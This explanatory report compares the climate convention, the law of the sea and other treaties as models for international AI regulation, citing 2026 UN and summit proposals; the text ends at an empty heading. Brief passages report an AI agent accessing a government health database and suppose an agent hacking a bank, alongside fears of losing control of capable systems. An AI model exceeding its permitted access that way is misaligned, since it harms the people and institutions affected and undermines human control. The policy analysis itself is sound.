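# Existing treaties as precedents for regulating AI internationally: the law of the sea, the climate convention and their rivals

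## Why the law of the sea and climate treaties are cited for AI

Governments that want international rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which existing treaty to learn from. "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked at the Asia Society in New York on 25 September 2026. He cited the agreements on the law of the sea and on climate change as examples of difficult but necessary negotiations, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). The first is the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers nearly every use of the oceans, from shipping and fishing to mining the deep seabed. The second is the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, in which states agreed on an aim and a set of institutions and left most of the detailed duties for later.

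The next day, at the UN General Assembly, he was more specific, saying that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. The climate convention is the best-known example. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan also suggested AI may need an international body to do some of the work that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do in their fields. The ITU sets common technical standards for telecoms networks, and the IAEA oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Headlines called this a proposal, but he offered no draft and described the convention only as an idea to explore and the institution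 as one the world "may" need.

Singapore depends on shipping, and a Singaporean diplomat, Tommy Koh, presided over the last two years of the law of the sea conference. AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan, in the same General Assembly speech, defended the convention as a collective interest because the largest economies need open sea lanes as much as the smallest do. He argued that shared rules restrain the strong and leave weaker states more room to act. A small state that expects to use frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) but not to build it would want much the same from an AI treaty. Garekar reports him saying that any lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models.

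### The calls of autumn 2026

Many speakers besides Balakrishnan raised AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A later count in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) put the number of leaders who raised it at 135. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a common international legal framework. The US government rejected global governance of AI outright, though it had reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

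The most widely signed text of that week came from Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The full text, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards, enable verification (checking that parties do what they promised) and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

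The text does not commit signatories to negotiate a treaty. It addresses its demand for "mandatory" testing to companies but does not specify who would compel them, so it is weaker than the call for binding international oversight that Garekar describes. Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed it at the launch on 21 September. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. No leader from the United States, China, France, Britain, India or Japan signed. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

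Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further by proposing a deadline. On 23 November, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety that Barbados and the UN co-hosted in Bridgetown, he called on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", and he urged them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wanted in it: common safety measures and testing methods, clear standards, a minimum of transparency, independent bodies to evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and help for every country in carrying all this out.

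A year is very short for a treaty, but it may be realistic for something less. States could adopt a "risk management framework" as a non-binding resolution instead of a framework convention. Guterres did not say which he meant, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide.

### How states build and run a treaty

Much of the argument over precedents is about procedure. The High Seas Treaty, a 2023 agreement to protect marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, is a convenient example of the steps involved because it is recent and grew out of the law of the sea convention.

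States first agree to negotiate. For a global treaty, the UN General Assembly often convenes a conference and gives it a mandate. Delegates then work through successive drafts under a president or chair, as they did under Rena Lee of Singapore in the high seas treaty talks. The conference adopts the final text by consensus if it can and otherwise by a vote, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state.

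Next, a state signs the treaty to declare its intention to join. It should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it has not yet accepted the treaty's duties. It accepts them through ratification, a formal act that usually follows approval by its parliament or another domestic body. A signatory may never ratify. The United States, for example, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and has never ratified it.

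A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications and a short wait. From then on, each state that has consented to be bound is a party. The High Seas Treaty needed 60 ratifications. It passed that number in September 2025, for entry into force in January 2026, according to Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore*. A low threshold lets a treaty take effect quickly, but perhaps without the states that matter most. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, which ensures that the important ones are included, but after thirty years it is still not in force.

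| Treaty | Conference or committee first met | Adoption | Ratifications required | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea convention | 1973 | 1982 | 60 | 1994 |
| Climate convention | 1991 | 1992 | 50 | 1994 |
| High Seas Treaty | 2018 | 2023 | 60 | 2026 |

The climate negotiators took only about fifteen months to get from their first session to an adopted text, partly because they left out the hardest questions. A treaty negotiated at the same speed would still not be ready to sign by Guterres's deadline.

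A conference of the parties (COP) governs most modern environmental treaties. It is a regular meeting of all the parties that reviews progress, adopts decisions and sets the budget. A secretariat, a small permanent staff, prepares the meetings and collects the parties' reports. Scientific bodies inside or outside the treaty give advice. One outside body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, is older than the climate convention. AI has reached a similar stage. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and held a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, although there is no treaty for either to serve.

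Parties can then change the rules in several ways. An amendment changes the treaty's text and normally needs a fresh round of ratifications, so the old and new rules may apply to different parties for some time. Technical lists and similar material are often placed in an annex, an attachment that parties can usually revise by an easier procedure. Under a framework convention, parties can add a protocol, a later treaty with specific duties that each state must ratify separately. They can also adopt an implementing agreement, such as the High Seas Treaty, which is a separate treaty that develops or changes how the parent treaty works without using its amendment clause.

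A state can also limit what it takes on by making a reservation when it joins, which is a statement that excludes or alters part of the treaty for that state. Some treaties, including the climate convention, forbid reservations. Some treaties include compulsory dispute settlement, which lets one party take another to a court or tribunal without asking its consent again, but many do not. States can usually withdraw lawfully after giving written notice, and the climate convention's notice period is one year.

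### Features of AI that a precedent has to fit

States designed these procedures for ships, gases and warheads. Five features of advanced AI decide how well any of them would carry over.

Few organisations can build the leading models, and most of those are private companies. At Bridgetown, Guterres spoke of power moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and said the capacity to weaponise AI lay with two countries and a limited number of firms. Having few companies to oversee helps a regulator, but treaties bind states, so a duty on a company has to pass through the law of the country that hosts it. If that country does not join the treaty, the duty does not bind the company. Governments have also tried going to the companies directly. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety,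 which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks force. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the principles to gain access to markets, which would give the text some force.

AI also changes much faster than treaties do. Balakrishnan estimated at the Asia Society that the United States led China in frontier models by perhaps six months. If that is right, the lead could change hands several times between the start of negotiations and the first ratification. Any rule that names a technique or a quantity of compute (the computing power used to train or run a model) risks being out of date before it binds anyone. Stubb and Støre tried to avoid this problem by tying their proposed institution to capability thresholds, but it is difficult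 to measure what a model can do and decide when it has crossed a threshold.

The same AI systems serve civilian and military purposes. Balakrishnan (2025), in *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, told the Security Council that AI could serve good ends as well as harmful ones. When France convened the Council on frontier AI in September 2026, it argued, according to the Center on International Cooperation, that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. Treaty drafters therefore cannot simply ban AI systems as they could warheads, which have no civilian use. A model that finds flaws in software can help to repair a hospital's network or to break into it. Inspection is also sensitive, because a government that opens a model to foreign examiners may be showing them part of its own arsenal.

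AI's effects can cross borders with little to stop them. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) built by OpenAI, an American company, had accessed a government health statistics database. Transboundary harm is lawyers' term for damage in one state from activities under another state's jurisdiction or control. The usual duty is due diligence, which requires proper efforts to prevent the harm but not a guarantee that none will occur. In Bridgetown an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should hold a "kill switch" to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and added that the kill switch should be a condition of the sale. Neither measure requires Barbados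 to have a say in how the laboratory trains its models, which may be why they appeal to a small state.

Finally, nearly everyone expects large benefits from AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), signed by Macron and others, describes AI as an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress. Balakrishnan opposes a halt and thinks the rivalry of the superpowers and the money at stake make it too late for one. He compares AI to a fast car that needs good brakes and traffic lights. Poorer countries are asking for more AI, and participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. A treaty designed only to eliminate something dangerous is therefore an awkward model. One that shares out a resource, or grants access in return for good behaviour, may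 be closer to what most governments want.

### Copying, borrowing and learning from failure

People who cite a treaty as a precedent can mean different things, so they often misunderstand each other.

Some people who cite existing treaties want to copy an institution. An "IAEA for AI" would be a standing agency with inspectors, and the case for it depends on whether AI has any counterpart to the conditions that let the IAEA work, such as a scarce material that inspectors can measure. Others want to borrow a single procedure. For instance, the parties to the main shipping safety treaty use tacit acceptance, which lets a change to the treaty take effect unless enough states object by a deadline. An AI treaty could adopt this procedure without resembling a shipping treaty in any other way, so the analogy can be much looser. Still others study a precedent for its failures. Industrial countries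 refused the law of the sea convention's original terms for seabed mining, and anyone drafting rules on sharing the gains from AI would want to know why. Other differences between seabed mining and AI hardly matter for that purpose, as long as the cause of the failure could recur.

At the Asia Society, Balakrishnan made a more modest claim than any of these. He cited the two treaties as proof that states can finish a hard negotiation when they have to. He was right, but that leaves open whether an AI treaty should resemble either one. He came closer to proposing a model to copy when he mentioned the ITU and the IAEA, though he spoke only of performing some of their functions.

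There are five competing views on which treaties, if any, should guide international AI regulation. Supporters of the climate model want states to agree on aims and institutions now and add duties as knowledge improves. Supporters of the law of the sea model want a single comprehensive settlement, in which each state accepts rules it dislikes to obtain rules it needs. Those who prefer the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, want narrow controls on a few things and trade restrictions against countries that stay outside. Advocates of the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties put inspection first because they think rivals will not keep promises unless they can check each other's compliance. Sceptics hold that none of these treaties is a good guide, because AI differs too much from what they govern or because the great powers will not accept such rules.

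These views differ most on three questions. How fast can the parties change the rules once the treaty is in force, given that AI models may change within months? What does the treaty offer a country harmed by activities it does not control, as in Mottley's hypothetical bank? Would the leading powers join, and stay once the rules became a burden to them? The law of the sea and climate conventions and their rivals all have long records on these questions.

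## The case for starting with a framework, as the climate convention did

When delegates adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in May 1992, scientists could not yet show that people were warming the planet. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had reported in 1990 that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more, and it did not find a discernible human influence until 1995. Governments disagreed about who should cut emissions and who should pay, and several depended on oil exports. UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* refers in its preamble to "many uncertainties in predictions of climate change". The governments concluded the treaty despite these uncertainties and disagreements, and postponed limits on emissions.

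Supporters of this model think governments are in much the same position with AI. Nobody knows how dangerous the next few generations of models will be, or which country's companies will build them. This uncertainty makes hard limits difficult to write, but it can make general rules easier to accept. A government that doesn't know whether it will be among the winners has a reason to want fair procedures, but that reason weakens once its companies have built a business that the rules would hurt. Waiting for the facts may not help either, because some will exist only if states agree to collect them in the same way. Before the climate convention, few countries had counted their greenhouse gas emissions.

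An early limit is also likely to be poor. If states had set emission limits in 1992, they would almost certainly have limited only the rich countries, which had produced most emissions until then. Most of the growth in emissions since has come from other countries.

The negotiators also had a recent success to copy. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained hardly any specific duties, and states added the Montreal Protocol to it only two years later. At that pace, binding climate limits would have arrived in the mid-1990s.

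Governments also settled early on who would run the talks. According to a legal history, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, developing countries felt that the IPCC's scientific process neglected their concerns, and they rejected a negotiating committee under the two UN agencies that had set up the IPCC. The General Assembly instead created its own committee in December 1990 and opened it to every member state. This probably made the text weaker, but it also meant that few governments could later say others had imposed the treaty on them.

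### What states agreed in 1992

Article 2 of the climate convention (United Nations, 1992) sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". States should reach that level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt, food production to continue and economies to develop sustainably. The article gives no figure for the level and no date for reaching it. The parties did not agree on a temperature limit of 2°C until 2010.

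Under the principles in Article 3, states have "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all must act but developed countries should go first, because they have emitted more and can afford more. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. They also should not use climate measures as disguised trade barriers.

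The duties are in Article 4, and most of them concern information. Every party must publish an inventory of its emissions, using comparable methods that the parties agree on. It must also publish a national programme for reducing emissions and adapting to climate change, and report on how it is carrying this out. The richer countries pay the full agreed cost of the developing countries' reports, so a lack of money does not excuse a country from reporting.

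The convention's nearest thing to an emissions limit applies only to the developed countries in Annex I. In one subparagraph, the parties recognise that a return to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade would help. The next gives the aim of returning to 1990 levels, but no date. The two can be read together as a target of 1990 levels by 2000, though a court would be unlikely to enforce it. The United States had refused a binding target, and this wording let it ratify in October 1992, five months after the convention was adopted.

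Annex I is out of date. The parties can revise the list only with the approval of the country concerned, and few countries volunteer for heavier duties. Singapore, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are still not on it. An AI treaty that put special duties on a list of countries with frontier developers would have the same problem, and its list would go out of date much sooner.

Articles 7 to 11 of the climate convention (United Nations, 1992) create its institutions. The Conference of the Parties (COP) is the supreme body and meets every year unless it decides otherwise. The secretariat and two committees open to every party prepare its work. One committee advises on science and technology, and the other assesses how well parties are carrying out the convention. A financial mechanism gives developing countries grants and cheap loans through existing institutions, under the COP's guidance. The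 Global Environment Facility, a fund with close ties to the World Bank, was the first to operate the mechanism, and the parties added a Green Climate Fund in 2010.

The convention's schedule of reviews also matters to anyone who wants to copy the design. The drafters knew that they had left out the limits, so in Article 4 they required the COP to review the adequacy of developed countries' commitments at its first session, again by the end of 1998, and then repeatedly until the convention met its objective.

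### Where the science comes from

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set up the IPCC in 1988. It answers to its own member governments, not to the COP. The IPCC assesses published literature and does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists, mostly unpaid, do this work in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts and the ways of cutting emissions. Other experts and then governments comment on the drafts.

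In an unusual final step, government delegates approve each long report's short summary for policymakers line by line, in a meeting that often runs through several nights. Every sentence needs consensus, and the scientists who wrote the report are present and can refuse any wording that their chapters do not support. This prevents delegates from adding false statements, but they can still leave out accurate material. In 2014 they removed several charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the groupings had implications for which countries should make cuts.

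A government that has approved every sentence of an IPCC summary finds it hard to dispute the findings when the COP meets. This has helped the climate talks a great deal, and delegations there argue far more about money and duties than about physics. But the IPCC process is slow. Its sixth assessment took about eight years, during which AI went from recognising photographs to proving theorems. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report every year. Governments do not approve its text line by line, so the panel can keep up better, but governments can also ignore it more easily.

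### Kyoto's targets and Paris's pledges

The review clause worked the first time. At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, the parties found the commitments inadequate and opened talks on new ones, on the condition that developing countries would take on none. Those talks produced the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The parties have never completed the second review, due by 1998, because they could not agree whether it should look at developing countries' duties. The item has stayed on the COP's agenda ever since without discussion.

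Kyoto set an emissions target for each industrialised party, from an 8 per cent cut for the European Union to a 10 per cent rise for Iceland, measured against 1990 and averaged over 2008 to 2012. Together the targets came to a cut of about 5 per cent. A compliance committee had one branch to help parties and another to enforce the rules. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent, and lost the right to sell emission allowances. The enforcement branch suspended Greece from the carbon market in 2008 over faulty emissions accounting, and Greece repaired its system within the year.

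The Kyoto Protocol succeeded on its own terms. All 36 countries that had targets and stayed in throughout the first period met them, although nine had to buy credits to do it. Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours met theirs without effort because their industries had collapsed after 1990. But the United States never joined, Canada left, and countries without targets, above all China, produced nearly all the growth in the world's emissions. A second round of targets took legal effect only on the last day of the period it covered.

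The 2015 Paris Agreement reversed the design. Every party makes a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and decides what to put in it. The idea came partly from the people running the talks. In IIED (2021), a publication of a London research institute, one of the two co-chairs recalled that the pair had put a decision on such pledges before the parties at Warsaw in 2013 on their own initiative. The co-chair argued that the concept would not have become a reality otherwise.

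| | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a target | Listed industrialised parties | Every party |
| Who sets it | All parties, by negotiation | Each government, for itself |
| Duty to meet it | Yes | No, only to pursue measures aimed at meeting it |
| How it changes | New negotiation and ratification | New pledge every five years |
| If a party misses it | Penalty and suspension from trading | Advice from an expert committee |

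The verbs in the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* show where the legal duties are. Each party "shall" prepare and communicate a pledge that it "intends to achieve", and it shall communicate a new one every five years. Each new pledge "will represent a progression" on the last, which expresses an expectation more than a duty. Parties must also report their emissions and their progress on their pledges. Outside experts review these reports, and other governments then discuss them. Every five years, beginning in 2023, the parties hold a global stocktake, which compares their combined efforts with the aim of keeping warming well below 2°C and pursuing 1.5°C. The stocktake assesses only collective progress, so it does not single out any country for having done too little.

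The Paris Agreement depends on embarrassment and habit. Each government makes a pledge, reports in public, learns that the combined pledges fall short, and is supposed to pledge more next time. The reporting rules must be applied in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner", and the compliance committee must also be non-adversarial and non-punitive. Governments that would never have accepted Kyoto's penalties accepted these terms. Some parts of the agreement are working. C2ES (2025), an American climate policy institute, lists among its achievements that developed and developing countries now report under a single system for the first time.

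Yet parties have struggled to meet even their duty to submit pledges on time. Health Policy Watch reported in *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* that only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced new targets for 2035 by the deadline of 30 September 2025. A year later, about two thirds of countries had done so.

### How consensus came to rule the COP

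The convention required the COP to adopt rules of procedure at its first session and allowed those rules to include majority votes for particular decisions. The parties drafted the rules but could not agree on the one about voting. Oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia, wanted consensus on matters of substance, and others wanted a large majority to be enough. Since 1995 the parties have applied the draft rules at every session without the voting rule, so they decide by consensus. In practice, this means that the president may declare a decision adopted if no party formally objects. The Paris Agreement took over the same rules of procedure, so it also lacks an agreed voting rule.

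Presidents of the climate conference have sometimes interpreted consensus loosely. At Cancún in 2010, Mexico's foreign minister, who was presiding, declared a package adopted over Bolivia's objection, arguing that consensus did not give one country a veto. It would be much riskier for a president to override Saudi Arabia or the European Union.

The latest COP, the thirty-first, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, showed what the rule can do. The Turkish and Australian presidency had prepared an overall political statement, the "Antalya pact". European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes how a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any language on fossil fuels. More than 130 parties then refused a text without it. As a compromise, the presidency proposed referring only to the "United Arab Emirates Consensus", the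 diplomatic name for a 2023 decision that had called for a transition away from fossil fuels. Fletcher's *COP31 Climate Summit That Could Not Say ‘Fossil Fuels’* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain, Norway, Panama and several island states rejected that too, after a record 44 hours of overtime, and the conference ended without a pact.

Accounts differ on which side blocked the pact. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU. They say it threatened to walk out while many developing countries were ready to accept a text they also disliked. Both accounts can be true, since under consensus each bloc could stop the other. A vote might not have saved the pact either. The convention has 198 parties, so 130 or so is close to two thirds. If all of them had voted for a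 stronger text, it might just have passed under a two-thirds rule, but it would have failed under a three-quarters rule.

Despite the collapse, the parties adopted decisions on finance, adaptation and help for workers in declining industries, although Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calls several of these limited or procedural. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to get 35 per cent of their final energy from electricity by 2035. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, spoke of "scope to improve, modernise and reform" the process. The agenda already included an item on how the parties take decisions, but Chatterjee and Kung report that it failed for lack of consensus and moved automatically to the next session.

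### Membership, emissions and warming

Few treaties have more parties than the climate convention, which has 198, including every UN member state. More than 190 parties also joined the Paris Agreement. The US government announced in January 2026 that it would leave the convention.

Global emissions, however, were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a measure that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale) in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to UNEP's latest annual summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives average growth rates of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 per cent since 2016. Working backwards from these rates gives roughly 37 billion tonnes for 1992. Annual emissions have therefore risen by about 60 per cent under a treaty whose purpose is to stop greenhouse gases from building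 up.

Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion. UNEP now describes warming beyond 1.5°C as unavoidable. According to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*, staying below that limit would have meant emitting no more than 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2026 onwards, an amount the world will emit in a little over three years at current rates. Limiting the overshoot to the smallest that UNEP still considers feasible would require emissions to fall 45 per cent by 2035. The new pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent if governments carried them out in full.

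The projections for the end of the century look better. When states adopted the Paris Agreement, forecasters expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). The 2026 edition gives 2.8°C on current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep all their latest pledges, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports. The figure for pledges is worse than a year earlier, when it was 2.3 to 2.5°C. UNEP had warned that the US withdrawal from Paris would by itself add about 0.1°C.

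### How much of the change Paris caused

On current policies, the improvement since 2015 is between 0.2 and 0.7°C, which would spare a great many people serious harm. People who credit Paris sometimes overstate its effect by starting from a higher figure. e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* recalls that scientists in 2015 thought warming of as much as 5°C possible, though that was near the top of the range, and quotes Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, as saying that the agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations".

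There is decent evidence that climate policies work. UNEP's 2026 summary reports that they have had a real effect on emissions, and that solar and wind power have exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement. *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, adds that policies and renewables kept emissions from growing even faster in 2024 and have helped more countries pass their peak in emissions. It is harder to show that governments adopted those policies because of the treaty. German subsidies and Chinese factories had made solar panels much cheaper before 2015. Emissions growth slowed from about 2016, but most of the first Paris pledges covered the years after 2020, and Chinese coal use had already levelled off for a time after 2013.

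The sceptics' best evidence comes from the pledges. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, observes that the countries on track to meet their targets have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would deliver. The third round of pledges, due in 2025, "barely" changed projected warming, according to UNEP's director in Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* attributed the apparent progress in that year's projections largely to accounting changes. UNEP's breakdown does not support that, since it attributed only a third of the 0.3°C improvement to methods and the rest to policies and pledges.

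No one can observe a world without the Paris Agreement, so the dispute over whether it helped is unlikely to end. It probably helped, mostly by giving every government a common goal and a regular date to announce something, and by giving campaigners and investors a public standard to hold governments to. There is little evidence that individual pledges forced governments to do what they would otherwise have refused.

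### What the record supports for AI

The climate convention is good evidence that states can build institutions quickly. It entered into force three years and three months after the General Assembly resolution that opened the talks. If the Assembly passed a similar resolution on AI early in 2027, a framework convention could be in force by the spring of 2030, with a secretariat, a common reporting system and money to help poorer countries take part.

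Binding limits took far longer. Kyoto's targets became binding in 2005, almost thirteen years after delegates adopted the convention, and they covered fewer than 40 parties. The Paris Agreement, which calls for a pledge from every country, did not take effect until 2016, and each country chooses its own pledge. On Kyoto's schedule, an AI convention adopted in 2028 would produce its first binding limits around 2041.

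In 1992, neither the United States nor developing countries would accept binding limits on their own emissions, so the realistic alternative to a weak treaty was probably no treaty. This weakens the objection that the framework let governments look busy while emissions rose. Governments may face much the same choice on AI today, which is the strongest argument for starting with a framework.

Two differences between climate change and AI should still worry supporters of a framework. The first is that climate damage builds up gradually. UNEP estimates that five more years of emissions at today's level raise the eventual peak in temperature by about 0.1°C, which is bad but leaves later governments able to prevent further damage. Some of the most feared harms from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a very capable system, could come suddenly, and a limit agreed afterwards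 would be of little use. The second is that what parties would have to report is harder to measure for AI. Burning a tonne of a given coal releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide in any country, so governments could agree fairly easily on how to count emissions. There is no such constant for what an AI model can do, and agreeing on how to measure it may take years of work that the climate parties never had to do.

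Some of the convention's faults are avoidable. Drafters could replace the list of countries with special duties with a test, such as whether a company on a country's territory trains models above an agreed level of capability, so that the group updates automatically. They could also write the voting rule into the treaty, before any party knows which decisions it will want to block. The climate parties left their voting rule to the first COP and are still discussing it thirty-one years later.

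## Framework conventions proposed and tried for AI

In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister suggested a framework convention on AI but offered no text. Two years earlier, researchers had outlined what such a treaty might contain, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, had adopted a narrower one.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a legal study from the Institute for Law & AI, Villalobos and Maas define a framework convention as a treaty in outline, usually open to all states, followed by protocols that fill in the details. The outline's commitments, however vague, legally bind every party from the day the treaty enters into force, and a party must honour them whether or not the others do. Usually only a party to the convention can join its protocols.

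Villalobos and Maas call the alternative the piecemeal approach, in which states negotiate a separate, detailed treaty for each problem and create no process for continuing the work. They worry that this would divide states into two blocs. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, in terms mild enough to protect their lead, while China and the countries left out of that deal wrote a rival treaty on sharing AI's benefits and limiting its risks. A framework could cover both subjects in general terms and leave the disputes for later negotiations. Their forecast was reasonable in 2024, but it looks less likely now that the US government rejects global governance of AI altogether, because the treaty between the United States and its allies may never be written.

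Their argument about timing has held up better. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do, and hard to control once its effects are clear, because too much depends on it by then. A framework lets states act early without guessing at the details. A detailed treaty drafted in a rush could leave them with bad rules for decades, because treaties are hard to amend. General duties also set only a minimum, so governments can adopt stricter rules at home.

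Villalobos and Maas acknowledge the drawbacks. A reluctant government may treat the minimum as all it must do, and it can ratify the vague convention while refusing every protocol. Protocols are also slow, and not only in the climate talks. Two protocols to the 1992 biodiversity convention took effect 10 and 21 years after the convention itself. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect four months after its parent treaty, is the exception. Villalobos and Maas also cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that the need for a framework is already a sign of deadlock, so negotiating a protocol with firm duties will also be long and difficult.

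### Their conditions for making it work

Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid in which states write firm duties into the convention wherever they already agree and leave only the disputed matters to protocols. Their example is the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which regulates shipments in detail but left the question of who pays for damage to a later protocol. The example is slightly awkward because states adopted that protocol in 1999, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

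They would add several things that most frameworks lack:

- a system for checking compliance from the start, even a basic one that the COP could develop without a protocol
- a list of protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines
- economic rewards for joining, such as access to other parties' markets or to some of the benefits of AI, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power.

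The proposal overestimates how much states already agree on. Under it, a convention could ban outright the development of highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that might be misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend) or that people could easily misuse. UN resolutions call for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", but a government can vote for those words without wanting to ban anything. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and few of their governments would agree to stop them. If the firm part of a hybrid convention covers only what every state accepts, it may not be much firmer than the rest.

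### A convention with its first protocol attached

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a convention and its first protocol together to shorten the wait for protocols. The convention would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks, and make decisions about its future in a way that people everywhere could regard as legitimate. The paper lists nine possible protocols under these aims, on subjects ranging from AI access to military uses.

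They would start with a Protocol on Global Public Safety and Security Risks from AI, which sorts systems by the danger they pose to the world:

| Risk | International rule |
|---|---|
| Low | None |
| Higher | National licensing, coordinated between countries and based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Extreme | Nobody may develop it until there are sufficient safety measures |

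A council would take the main political decisions, with scientific advice from a commission. An agency would set standards and monitor the parties, the joint laboratory would do research, and some form of tribunal would settle disputes. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to eventually apply everywhere, so that no country can build a system that endangers the rest. They would allow the ban to end once safety improves, unlike some proposals to cap or halt AI development altogether.

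The CIGI plan is much more specific than most calls for a treaty, so its difficulties are easier to see. Its upper tiers govern development, so someone has to judge how dangerous a model will be before a company builds it. The joint laboratory would take over the most valuable work from the companies that now lead it and the countries that host them. A core group without the United States and China would achieve little on safety, because its members would have few of the relevant companies to license.

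Cass-Beggs and colleagues are more likely to succeed with their proposal to share AI's benefits. They argue that governments and companies will promise more before the gains arrive than after, and cite the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of world output. Poorer countries might join a convention for a share of the benefits alone, but a company that pledges profits before earning them may later try to escape the pledge.

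### The Council of Europe's convention

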